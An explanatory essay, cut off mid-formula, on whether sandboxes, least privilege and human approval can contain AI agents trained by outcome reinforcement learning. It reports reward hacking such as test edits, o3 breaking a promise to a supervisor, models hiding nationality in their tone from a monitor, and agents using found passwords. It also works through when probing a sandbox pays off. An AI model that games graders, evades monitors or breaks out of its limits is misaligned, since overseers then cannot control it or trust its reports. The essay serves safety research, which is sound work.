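# Can deployment restrictions contain an AI model trained into long-range goals?

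## What does it mean to contain a model with long-range goals?

Containing an AI model means keeping its effects within the job someone gave it. Developers can work towards this by training the model so that it tends to do the job and nothing more. They can also use deployment restrictions, which leave the finished model unchanged but limit what it can reach or do. These restrictions can set which tools the model may call, which files it may change, whether it has a network connection, and how long it runs before a person checks on it.

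Developers increasingly reward models for the final result of long tasks, which has raised the question of whether such restrictions are enough. This training may leave a model with a long-range goal, meaning one it can't fulfil within the current task. Such a model could have reasons to use its tools for purposes nobody assigned.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails five automated tests. The agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory. It reads the code, edits some files, runs the tests again and hands back a patch, a set of changes for the company to adopt. What else might the agent do during the task or afterwards?

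### Training for text and training for results

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of text. Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that this stage optimises prediction, not the behaviour of an assistant. A purely pretrained model that receives a failing test will continue the text as similar texts do. The continuation could be a repair or a forum post complaining about the same error, and nothing in pretraining checks whether a repair works.

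Outcome reinforcement learning adds the check by rewarding a model for the final result of a task, whatever steps it took. An early, simple version appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where a program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran its code against test cases. Newer versions apply the same idea to long stretches of work with tools. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method from NVIDIA and Tsinghua University, uses almost exactly the task of the five failing tests. The agent starts from the original faulty code, inspects and edits it over many turns, and submits a patch. A test suite then runs, and the reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. This whole run is one episode, meaning a single training attempt at a task, from its start to the reward.

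Training works by comparing the model's attempts. In the standard method that Liufu and colleagues use as their baseline, the model makes eight separate attempts at the same fault. For an attempt with result y, the algorithm computes an "advantage".

A = (y − m) / s,

where m is the average of the other seven results and s is their standard deviation. (If the other seven are all alike, it skips the division.) Suppose two attempts pass and six fail. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of about +2.27 and each failing one about −0.59. The algorithm applies that single number to all the valid text the model wrote during the attempt, making the text of passing attempts more likely in future and the text of failing attempts less likely. Apart from a fixed penalty for malformed output, it does not look at individual steps. If the attempt passes, a careful diagnosis and a lucky guess get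 the same push. So does an edit that disables the test.

That last possibility is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The AI company Reflection treats it as a routine hazard in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which notes that a model may modify the tests, write the expected answers into the code, or exploit weaknesses in the evaluation software. Reflection had a second model judge the patches that passed the tests, and a flagged patch earned no credit for correctness. The company updated the judge's rubric during training as the model being trained discovered new hacks.

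Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion fragments of text. Reinforcement learning then generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. The median attempt took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% ran for more than an hour, but about one training step in five included at least one attempt that had lasted over six hours.

These durations bear on the horizon, which is how far into the future training rewards consequences or a model considers them. The two can differ, and much of the dispute over long-range goals comes from that difference. For the training horizon, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), defines the episode as the stretch of time after which a model could ignore all consequences without training penalising it. He distinguishes this from the natural-looking unit that engineers call an episode, such as one game of chess, because the two do not always coincide.

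The software example shows how the horizon can change while the task stays the same. When a patch fails, the method of Liufu and colleagues restores the original code and lets the model try again with the failed patch and error messages in view. The method scores each attempt on its own result, so a failed first attempt earns no reward even if the second succeeds. Liufu and colleagues considered scoring both attempts on the final result but rejected it. Training would then have rewarded a failed first patch for setting up a good second one, which would have extended the horizon across both attempts.

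### Persistence, scoring well, and goals that outlast the episode

Describing a model's "goal" is a way of summarising its behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, defines a motivation for X as a pattern in the model that favours actions the model predicts will lead to X. This definition doesn't require the model to have feelings or a distinct internal component that contains the goal.

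Suppose the agent with the five failing tests cannot install a library it needs because the network blocks the download. It comes across a password for the company's release server in a configuration file and uses it to fetch the library. This behavior could have three quite different explanations.

It may be plain persistence, a learned disposition to keep trying when blocked instead of stopping or asking. Persistence needs no aim beyond the user's own. OpenAI described this pattern in July 2026, in a report on a long-running model that tended to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of what the user had asked for. A merely persistent agent would have left the password alone if the download had worked the first time, and it would have no further use for the password once the tests passed.

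The agent may instead want a good score. A reward-seeking model chooses actions because it believes its grader will reward them, and Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews when the firm wants good widgets. It might fetch the library, but it might equally rewrite the five tests if that looked easier and likely to escape notice. It doesn't care what happens after the grading. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, one running copy of a reward-seeking model would readily inform on another if doing so raised its own reward, because it cares only about the current episode.

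The agent may instead have a long-range goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within a ten-minute window. It could learn "get coins in these ten minutes", but it could also learn "get as many coins as possible, ever", and the two may earn the same reward because training doesn't measure what happens after the tenth minute. In the company's case, the model might have come to favour keeping its own code in use for years. It would probably fix the tests well, but the password would still be valuable to it after they passed. It might not use the password today if doing so risked discovery.

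The same act can fit three explanations, and a training score will not distinguish them. *The behavioral selection model* describes a coding agent that earns reward from passed tests and from a second model's rating. In that simplified setting, the top score can go to a reward-seeker, a model with a long-term goal that requires influence, or a model with a well-tuned set of narrow habits. The three behave differently in deployment, where the circumstances differ from training. The incidents of 2026, in which persistent models got past some of the limits they met, raise the same problem of interpretation in real systems.

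### Kinds of restriction, and what it is to work like a tool

Restrictions limit a model's affordances, which are the things in its surroundings that it can use to act, such as a tool, a network connection or a credential like the stray password.

A technical limit is a restriction that the surrounding system enforces. It holds whatever the model chooses, unless the system has a flaw. The company could run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. It could also follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. Here, the agent would be able to change the source files but not the tests, and would have no password within reach. A cap on running time is also a technical limit. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on another model trained to repair software, describes a system that allows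 the agent at most 200 turns per attempt.

An instructed limit is one that the model is told about and must choose to follow. "Do not edit the tests" is an instructed limit if the files remain editable, and so is "do not use credentials you come across". Such limits can fail even when the model has no hostile aim, because it has to keep remembering them as it works. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it trained the later model specifically to retain them.

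Human approval means that a person decides whether the model's proposal takes effect. For example, an engineer reads a patch before it goes into the product. In OpenAI's version, the person decides only when a monitor pauses the work. The monitor reviews the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, and it can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. The pause is a technical limit, but the decision is only as good as the person's understanding of what the model has done, and a patch of four thousand lines is harder to understand than a patch of three.

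People often describe technical limits and instructions in the same words. "The agent has no internet access" may mean that the agent has no connection or that its instructions tell it not to go online. The difference matters a great deal if the model has its own reasons to go online, because it could ignore the instructions.

If the restrictions succeed, the model works like a tool. It does the assigned job, affects nothing else, and stops. An outside observer can check this from behaviour alone, without knowing what the model wants. For the company, success means that the five tests pass because the fault is gone, the logs show no changes outside the source files and no unexpected connections, and no process keeps running after the agent hands over the patch. The patch needs the same scrutiny, since a hidden weakness in it would extend the model's influence well past the end of the session.

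### Two views of the matter

On one view, a model trained this way will exploit any opening it finds. Outcome training in effect searches over millions of attempts for whatever produces the result, and it strengthens a successful way around an obstacle as readily as honest work. Reflection's constantly changing rubric is a small sign of how inventive that search can be. If the model also has a goal that outlasts the session, almost any extra access becomes worth having, because resources and freedom from interruption help with nearly every aim. The company has to close every gap, since the model needs only one. It can't do this by removing all access, because the agent needs some to repair software. Redwood Research extends the worry to reward-seekers, arguing that with enough capability and enough affordances, taking control by force could become the most reliable way to secure even a modest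 reward. A model with a long-range goal may look perfectly well behaved while no opening exists.

The opposing view is that tight limits make the model work like a tool, whatever its goals. Those goals can affect the world only through actions, and the surrounding system determines which of the model's outputs become actions. If the sandbox has no connection, an attempt to send a file elsewhere fails in the same way whether the model is loyal, confused or treacherous. The company then doesn't need to identify the model's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. It has an engineering task instead: grant few permissions, keep sessions short, wipe the environment between them, have a person check the important steps, and fix flaws as they are found. These defences can be designed for the worst motives, so they also cover milder ones, as Redwood Research grants for early systems. The model may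 also test the limits less than the first view supposes. If it sees no promising way past them, it has little to gain from trying, and doing the job may be its best option.

Both positions are older than the current training methods. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. He wrote that an agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then executes it, while a tool makes the same calculation and reports the result to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. He thought most software already kept calculation and execution separate, and that people could grant more autonomy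 gradually, dropping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable.

The test-fixing agent edits files and runs commands itself, so it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The company could bring it closer by letting it only propose a patch. But Karnofsky's tool had no wants at all, which is why he saw no reason to expect deception from it. He explicitly distinguished it from an unfriendly AI "trapped in a box", which is what a restricted agent with a long-range goal would be. Today's second view adopts the behaviour of tool AI but can't rely on the system having no wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* by reclassifying the proposal as a "planning Oracle", a system that answers questions about what to do. Years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also challenged the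 habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with a goal of its own.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists his main forms of capability control: boxing, which limits contact with the outside world; stunting, which limits the system's abilities or its access to information; incentives, which reward cooperation; and tripwires, which shut the system down if it crosses some boundary. A sandbox is a form of boxing, and OpenAI's pausing monitor is a mild tripwire. Outcome training affects motivation, whether or not its designers intend it to.

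Readers already disagreed about containment. The guide's own comment is that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving people a way to use it fully. It also quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simply pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary.

Which of the two views is right depends on four questions. The first is whether training on long tasks leaves models with goals that outlast the episode. If it does not, restrictions only have to handle persistence and the pursuit of a score, which is still hard but ends with the task. If it does, the second question is whether those goals give a model reason to push against its limits, or whether it is usually better served by doing the job and stopping. The third is whether the limits hold when a model has reason to push. A flawless technical limit makes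 the first two answers irrelevant for everything it covers, but an instructed limit depends on them entirely. The fourth is whether growing capability changes the answer, since a more capable model may be better at finding flaws and its owners will want to give it more to do.

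## Does long-horizon training give models goals that outlast the task?

Outcome reinforcement learning can respond only to what happens before the reward arrives, so the effects of the test-fixing agent's patch next month can't change its score. If the agent still comes out of training with a goal for next month, that goal must have arisen indirectly. There are reasonable arguments that this could happen, but the experiments mostly concern the goals models learn for the period that training rewards.

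### How a goal could outgrow its training

Carlsmith points out that if a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no update to the model can depend on anything its actions cause more than six months later. Six months is an upper limit, and in practice the limit may be far shorter. But it applies only to what training directly encourages, and the trained model may have goals that extend further, as the coin collector in his example does.

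A model could end up with a goal that outlasts its task simply because nothing prevents it. Training doesn't remove every imperfection, so a long-range goal could survive even if it earned slightly less reward than the short one. The long-range goal may also be easier to learn. "Get coins" is arguably simpler than "get coins until the tenth minute and then stop caring", and if learning favours simple solutions, the model could learn the version without a deadline. Carlsmith adds that the simpler goal might even earn more reward, if it frees some of the model's capacity for collecting coins. He cites evolution as a precedent. Natural selection has run for only a few billion years and can't have favoured anyone for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people do try to influence events that far ahead. This shows that such an overshoot is possible, but it is weak evidence that overshoots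 are common, since most people don't plan on that scale.

Carlsmith also describes how developers might give a model long-range goals deliberately, since they often want it to care about distant outcomes. A company that wants long-term profit can't wait ten years to score each decision, so it rewards decisions that look likely to increase profit later. The model might learn only to impress whoever does the scoring. But if the scoring is good enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be to actually pursue long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that training would then push directly towards a long-range goal, even though the distant results never feed back into it. This seems the most ordinary of his routes, since customers have good reasons to prefer an agent that cares whether its software still works next year. A developer who trains for this may give the model a long-range goal that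 is slightly different from the intended one.

Training can also produce behavior that benefits later episodes, even when it is meant to reward only the current one. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the agent that plays the next day. If each day is a separate episode, training should teach the agent to take its point. In 2020 experiments that Carlsmith cites, Krueger and colleagues found that simple agents did learn this under standard policy-gradient training, the family of methods that produced the test-fixing agent. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available action, were designed to ignore later days' rewards, but under some settings they still gave the points away almost 90% of the time.

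Selection among trained models could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This would favor an agent that sacrificed early games to win the last, even though no single game's reward would. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may have a much weaker effect than the training on each game.

### The argument from the length of training

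Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, disagrees about what to expect by default. Speaking for himself on the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he agreed that developers could easily accidentally train a model to deceive. But he doubted that they would ever use training attempts that last a year, and said reinforcement learning might cover "a week or a month at most". He therefore predicts a model that takes every opportunity to cheat or collect reward within that span. He thinks a model would need a much longer-range goal before taking over the world became a sensible way to achieve it.

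Shah then conceded that deceptive habits learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, saying "I don't think we have an argument that rules it out". He considers this plausible enough to work on, but doesn't think people should predict it.

Shah and Carlsmith disagree less than they first appear to, since Carlsmith mainly describes what could happen and Shah disputes what probably will. How strong Shah's inference is depends on what goal the model has learned. If the goal is a high score, the inference is a good one, because the score arrives after a week and there is no later one to pursue. The inference is much weaker if the goal is something the score measures, such as working software or profit. Software goes on working or failing after the week ends, so a model that values working software would need some further reason to stop caring then. Training horizons also keep lengthening,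 so the span isn't fixed at a week.

### How far the reward reaches

Shah is also the senior author of an experiment on part of this question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a short-sighted alternative. Ordinary training credits a step with its own reward and with the rewards that follow later in the episode. MONA credits the step only with its own reward and an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, made without seeing how things turn out. At the first step,

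ordinary training maximises r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …
MONA maximises r₁ + a₁,

where r is the reward at each step and a is the approval. (The general formula for ordinary training can give later rewards less weight.) Both methods received exactly the same supervision, so the difference lay in how far back the rewards travelled.

In one setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a small programming problem and then write code that passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught Gemini to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expect the same output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It scored high in training but low on separate, better tests. The MONA-trained version had a lower training score but did better on the separate tests. The set-up is somewhat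 artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

In a second setting, Gemini rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of a Welsh applicant with the same income and expenses, and the monitor rarely penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's decisions changed, but those of the MONA-trained model did not.

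The third setting was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. The episode ended once a camera detected a block going in, but the agent could use one block to obstruct the camera's view and then score twice. Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training optimized for, and the longer the horizon, the more likely the agent was to obstruct the camera.

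These results support the part of Shah's argument that links how far ahead a model plans to how far ahead its reward extends. They don't show that the model has no plans beyond that point, because the researchers measured behaviour only within the episode, and the language-model episodes were just two steps long. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA only removes the training incentive for multi-step schemes. A model that acquired a "character" in some other way might still pursue them. MONA's approval term also closely resembles Carlsmith's profit example, because it immediately rewards steps that look good for the long run. A developer could use it to train an agent that has a very short optimisation horizon but cares a lot about the future.

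MONA's protection is also easy to lose. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The coded nationality reappeared because approval again depended on results.

### What training taught o3 about its grader

A model that aims for its grader's approval and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

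The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 without any safety training. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that preferred list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users who preferred ordinary loops. The paired copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences and showed no AI model acting on them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

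Both copies then wrote code. If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the basic measure is

gap = R(grader wants them, users don't) − R(users want them, grader doesn't).

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. For the main comparison, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages so that changes in a habit already near 0% or 100% could still register. They repeated the comparison for three neutral style habits and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. This took 36 trained copies per checkpoint, which they compared on 14 coding evaluations.

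On average across the evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gap between authorities changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, so the late model had not just become more suggestible in general. The growth was clear on some evaluations and weak or uncertain on others.

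In another test, with more at stake, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although the coding task was hard to finish without it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the run. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late model reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, planned to make the promise and break it, and did so. The gap also widened in a second test, which put pressure on the model to falsify regulatory reports.

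Reward hacking appears to be associated with this. Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for OpenAI's original open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had evidently learned something broader than how to do that.

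Still, the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. So the attempt doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it is a reason not to assume that outcome training has this effect on every model.

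### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Working out what the grader wants is useful on almost any task, which is why Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking. Other researchers have tried to make this idea mathematical. They start from a rule for how any trait spreads through training. For a small update,

change in the trait's share = k × π × Ā,

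where π is the share of attempts that show the trait, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts (how far they outscored the other attempts at the same task), and k is a constant for the speed of learning. A trait that turns up more often in good attempts becomes more common, whether or not it made them good.

Biologists use the same relation, as part of the Price equation, to follow traits through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, not on a second trait that the researchers gave to some actions. That trait spread when it was correlated with high quality and declined when it was correlated with poor quality, and the equation tracked both curves closely. If no action had the trait to begin with, training could not change how common it was.

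Large-scale training provides some evidence too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* applies the same reasoning to reward, which should rise faster when scores vary more across attempts at the same task. Reflection set the learning constant from one run, then predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

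*Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, uses a toy model of this kind to ask when reward-seeking should win. It has to compete with habits that score well without any thought of a grader. A model could in principle memorise the right moves for every training task and never represent reward at all. The essay writes the expected reward in one training environment as

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt, s is its success rate when it does, and l is its success rate when it relies on local habits. Training can increase R by raising p, provided s is larger than l, or by improving the habits.

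Suppose the test-fixing agent thinks about its grader in 1% of attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. In the toy model p and l each follow an S-shaped curve, and training moves the agent along both curves towards higher reward. If the two are equally easy to learn and s stays fixed, the initial pushes along the curves are

for reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(s − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.004
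for the local habit: (1 − p) × l(1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24.

The push on the habit is about sixty times stronger. By the time reward-seeking is at all common, l will have risen almost to s, and thinking about the grader will no longer bring much benefit.

Suppose the agent is trained on 100 kinds of task instead of one, and that a habit learned on one kind is useless on the others, while thinking about the grader carries over completely. The hundred small pushes on reward-seeking then add up to about 0.4, while each habit still gets only 0.24, so reward-seeking gets a stronger push than any one of the habits it competes with. If the developer instead spreads the original amount of training over the 100 kinds of task, every figure shrinks a hundredfold and the ratio stays the same. The essay's simulations went up to 10,000 environments, and the rarer reward-seeking was at the start,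 the more variety it needed in order to win.

Later, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a more formal framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their "Trait Selection Decomposition" measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

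The conclusion depends on the toy model's assumptions that every attempt falls into one of two bins, that reward-seeking starts with an advantage, and that reward-seeking transfers at least as well as the habits do. Its author advises against taking the details too seriously. Variety should also favour anything else that carries over, such as arithmetic, careful reading, or a sincere habit of doing what the user asked. Whether reward-seeking beats sincerity would then depend largely on how often graders reward the wrong thing.

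A toy model from Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrates this last point. In it, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack succeeds on all of them. If the AI rarely tries the hack at first, training strengthens honest work. Once honest work dominates, the remaining gain comes from the hack, so with enough training the hack takes over.

### When two goals earn the same reward

Nothing in this mathematics favours a goal for being long-range. Carlsmith's two coin-collecting goals, one with a deadline and one without, may lead to the same behaviour until the deadline. If they do, they would have the same average advantage, and the reward would not favour either.

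Even when two goals earn equal reward, training can favor one over the other. Geodesic proved for its toy model that when two options are equally good, and better than some alternative, whichever is more common at the start pulls further ahead throughout training, because each update depends on how often the model tries an option as well as on how well the option does. Geodesic also simulated a model with two possible motives, one aligned and one misaligned, that did equally well on the training task but behaved differently elsewhere. The success curves in training looked identical whatever the starting mixture, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive turned out well in new situations.

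If long-range and short-range goals tie, the outcome may depend on what the model was like before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect of training history in a deliberately simple setting. They trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one target each. Another 96 learned one target and then had a second stage of training, usually on a different target. Brown and Young then put all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

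The agents had not been taught how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents preferred that feature more strongly and learned weaker preferences for the second target's new features.

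The agents were small image-processing networks, and Brown and Young tested preferences about colour and shape, not time, so the study doesn't show that an agent rewarded for results over ten minutes will care about the eleventh minute. But the agents had preferences that their reward didn't require, and an earlier stage of training had partly determined them. This makes it harder to assume that a model will have no particular preference about things its reward doesn't cover.

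Language models are first pretrained on text full of people with careers, children, causes and grudges, so long-range aims are plentiful in the material they start from. This matters because selection can act only on traits that are already present to some degree. It is unknown whether long-range aims appear often enough in a model's attempts at coding tasks for training to favor them over shorter-range aims that score equally well. Most of those attempts may involve no thought about the long term.

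### Which goals the evidence supports

Models have been shown to cheat for reward within an episode, both in the *MONA* experiments and in ordinary practice. Redwood Research says current systems routinely hard-code test answers, train on the test set and play down problems. It considers this misbehaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", its name for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Reward-seeking is the classic example, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives in the family are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

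The evidence for a general interest in what graders want is good for o3 and for the model that Redwood trained to cheat, but thinner for other models. It also leaves open why a model wants approval, which matters for containment. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Either kind of model would break the promise if it believed the grader favoured doing so. The 87% is therefore compatible with a hidden long-range goal, but an interest in the score explains it just as well with fewer assumptions.

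Outcome training alone may produce goals that extend past the episode, but this remains a conjecture. Carlsmith's arguments make it credible, and work by Geodesic and by Brown and Young suggests how it might happen. But none of these experiments gave a language model a reason to pursue outcomes after its reward and then tested whether it did. The contrastive method could probably be adapted to test this. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its work stays in use after the session and another that the system deletes everything, while both expect the same grade. If the copies behaved differently, at least one would be responding to something beyond the grade.

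Until someone runs such a test, Shah's prediction is the better default for models whose training rewards only the result of a bounded task. It is less convincing for models that developers deliberately train to look after a company's interests over months or years. Those developers would be trying to give the model a long-range goal, so the goal wouldn't have to arise from a tie or a quirk of learning.

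## When does a goal give a model reason to push against its limits?

A model can have a goal that extends beyond its task and still work within its restrictions. Whether it pushes against them depends on what it would lose by trying and how much weight it gives to the later gain.

### Why a limit can be an obstacle

The instrumental argument starts with a model that picks the actions it expects to serve its goal best. Most goals are easier to reach with extra tools, longer running time, working credentials, or an assurance that nobody will switch the system off halfway. A restriction withholds some of these. Getting round it would help the model reach its goal, so the model has a reason to try unless the attempt is likely to hurt that goal more than help it.

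An agent that wants five tests to pass and an agent that wants its code to stay in use for years both have a use for the password to the release server, even if neither is malicious or values power for its own sake. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

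A goal gives a model reason to push against its limits only under certain conditions. The model has to plan, because habits that happen to produce good patches don't compare ways of getting more access. It also has to know that a limit exists, that there may be a way round it, and that the extra access would be useful. Carlsmith includes both conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he expects incentives towards power-seeking to appear by default in systems that do "strategically aware agentic planning" in pursuit of problematic objectives. Finally, the benefit has to arrive within the period the goal covers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accordingly ties its prediction of power-seeking to "broadly-scoped" goals.

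Even when all this holds, something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Bostrom's standard statement of the argument fails to distinguish being useful from being pursued. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He says that showing AI systems will disempower humanity requires showing both that they will want power and that they will care very little about what they destroy to get it.

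Thorstad's objection is strong against arguments for catastrophe, which are his target, but it is less useful to a company that wants to contain a coding agent. He grants that he might sometimes bend his scruples, and a model with fairly good values could still use a password it happens to find, since that is a much smaller step than robbing a bank.

### What a probe is worth

Suppose the test-fixing agent could spend part of its session probing its sandbox for a flaw. The lost time costs it 0.3 of the reward it would otherwise earn in this episode. There is a 5% chance that the probe gives it lasting access, which would be worth an extra 0.5 in every later episode. Each later episode that the agent counts then adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the expected gain, so if it counts N of them,

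net value of probing = 0.025 × N − 0.3.

A model that cares only about this episode has N = 0 and doesn't probe, because probing would lose it 0.3. At N = 12 the gain from probing equals the loss, so a model that counts more than 12 later episodes does better by probing. If it counts 100, the net value of probing is 2.2, more than it could earn from two perfect episodes of honest work.

A model's concern for the future might fade gradually instead of stopping after a fixed number of episodes. If it values each episode at a fraction γ of the one before, the later episodes are together worth γ/(1 − γ) full ones. This total exceeds 12, the threshold for probing, when γ is greater than 12/13, or about 0.92. A model with γ = 0.95 would therefore probe, while one with γ = 0.90 would not. Such a small difference in how quickly concern fades would be hard to detect in a model's ordinary work.

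The company can make probing its restrictions less worthwhile for the model. If better engineering cuts a probe's chance of success from 5% to 1%, the model has to care about more than 60 later episodes before a probe is worthwhile. If the company wipes the environment after every session and this removes any access the model gained, a probe isn't worthwhile no matter how many later episodes the model cares about.

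Suppose there is a further 5% chance that the company notices the probe and withdraws the model, which would otherwise have earned 0.6 in each later episode. Each later episode now contributes 0.025 − 0.03 = −0.005. Under these odds, a model with a longer horizon has more reason to leave the sandbox alone, because the loss adds up over more episodes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a similar effect in simple agents that act on a limited budget and may not survive if they gamble with it. In one of its examples, the agent chose a risky action when planning 100 steps ahead but not when planning 200 steps ahead. A longer horizon therefore increases the expected gain or loss from probing, and the odds of success and discovery determine whether it is a gain or a loss.

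### When the task cannot be done within the limits

The episode-bound model behaved well in this example because it had reward to lose by probing. Suppose now that the five tests can't pass without a library that the network blocks. Honest work will earn nothing, so the model no longer loses 0.3 by probing. If the probe has a 5% chance of getting the library in time, and a passing patch earns 1, then probing is worth 0.05 and stopping is worth 0. The model probes, even though it doesn't care what happens after the episode.

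A long-range goal is therefore enough to make a model push against its limits if the model plans and the odds are favourable, but a model can also push without one. A model whose only goal is a good score will push whenever the limits keep it from getting one. This matters for interpreting the 2026 incidents, because an agent that breaks out of its restrictions to finish a job may have no goal beyond that job.

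A developer can discourage the model from probing its limits by rewarding it for stopping. If success earns 1 and an honest report that the task is impossible earns 0.1, reporting beats a probe with a 5% chance of success. But if the probe has a 20% chance, the report has to earn more than 0.2. The grader also has to tell impossible tasks from difficult ones, or training will teach the model to give up on difficult work.

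### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The probing example assumed that extra access would be worth 0.5 to the model. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the question of whether such access would be useful for most goals. It uses a standard model of decision-making with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

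They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)],

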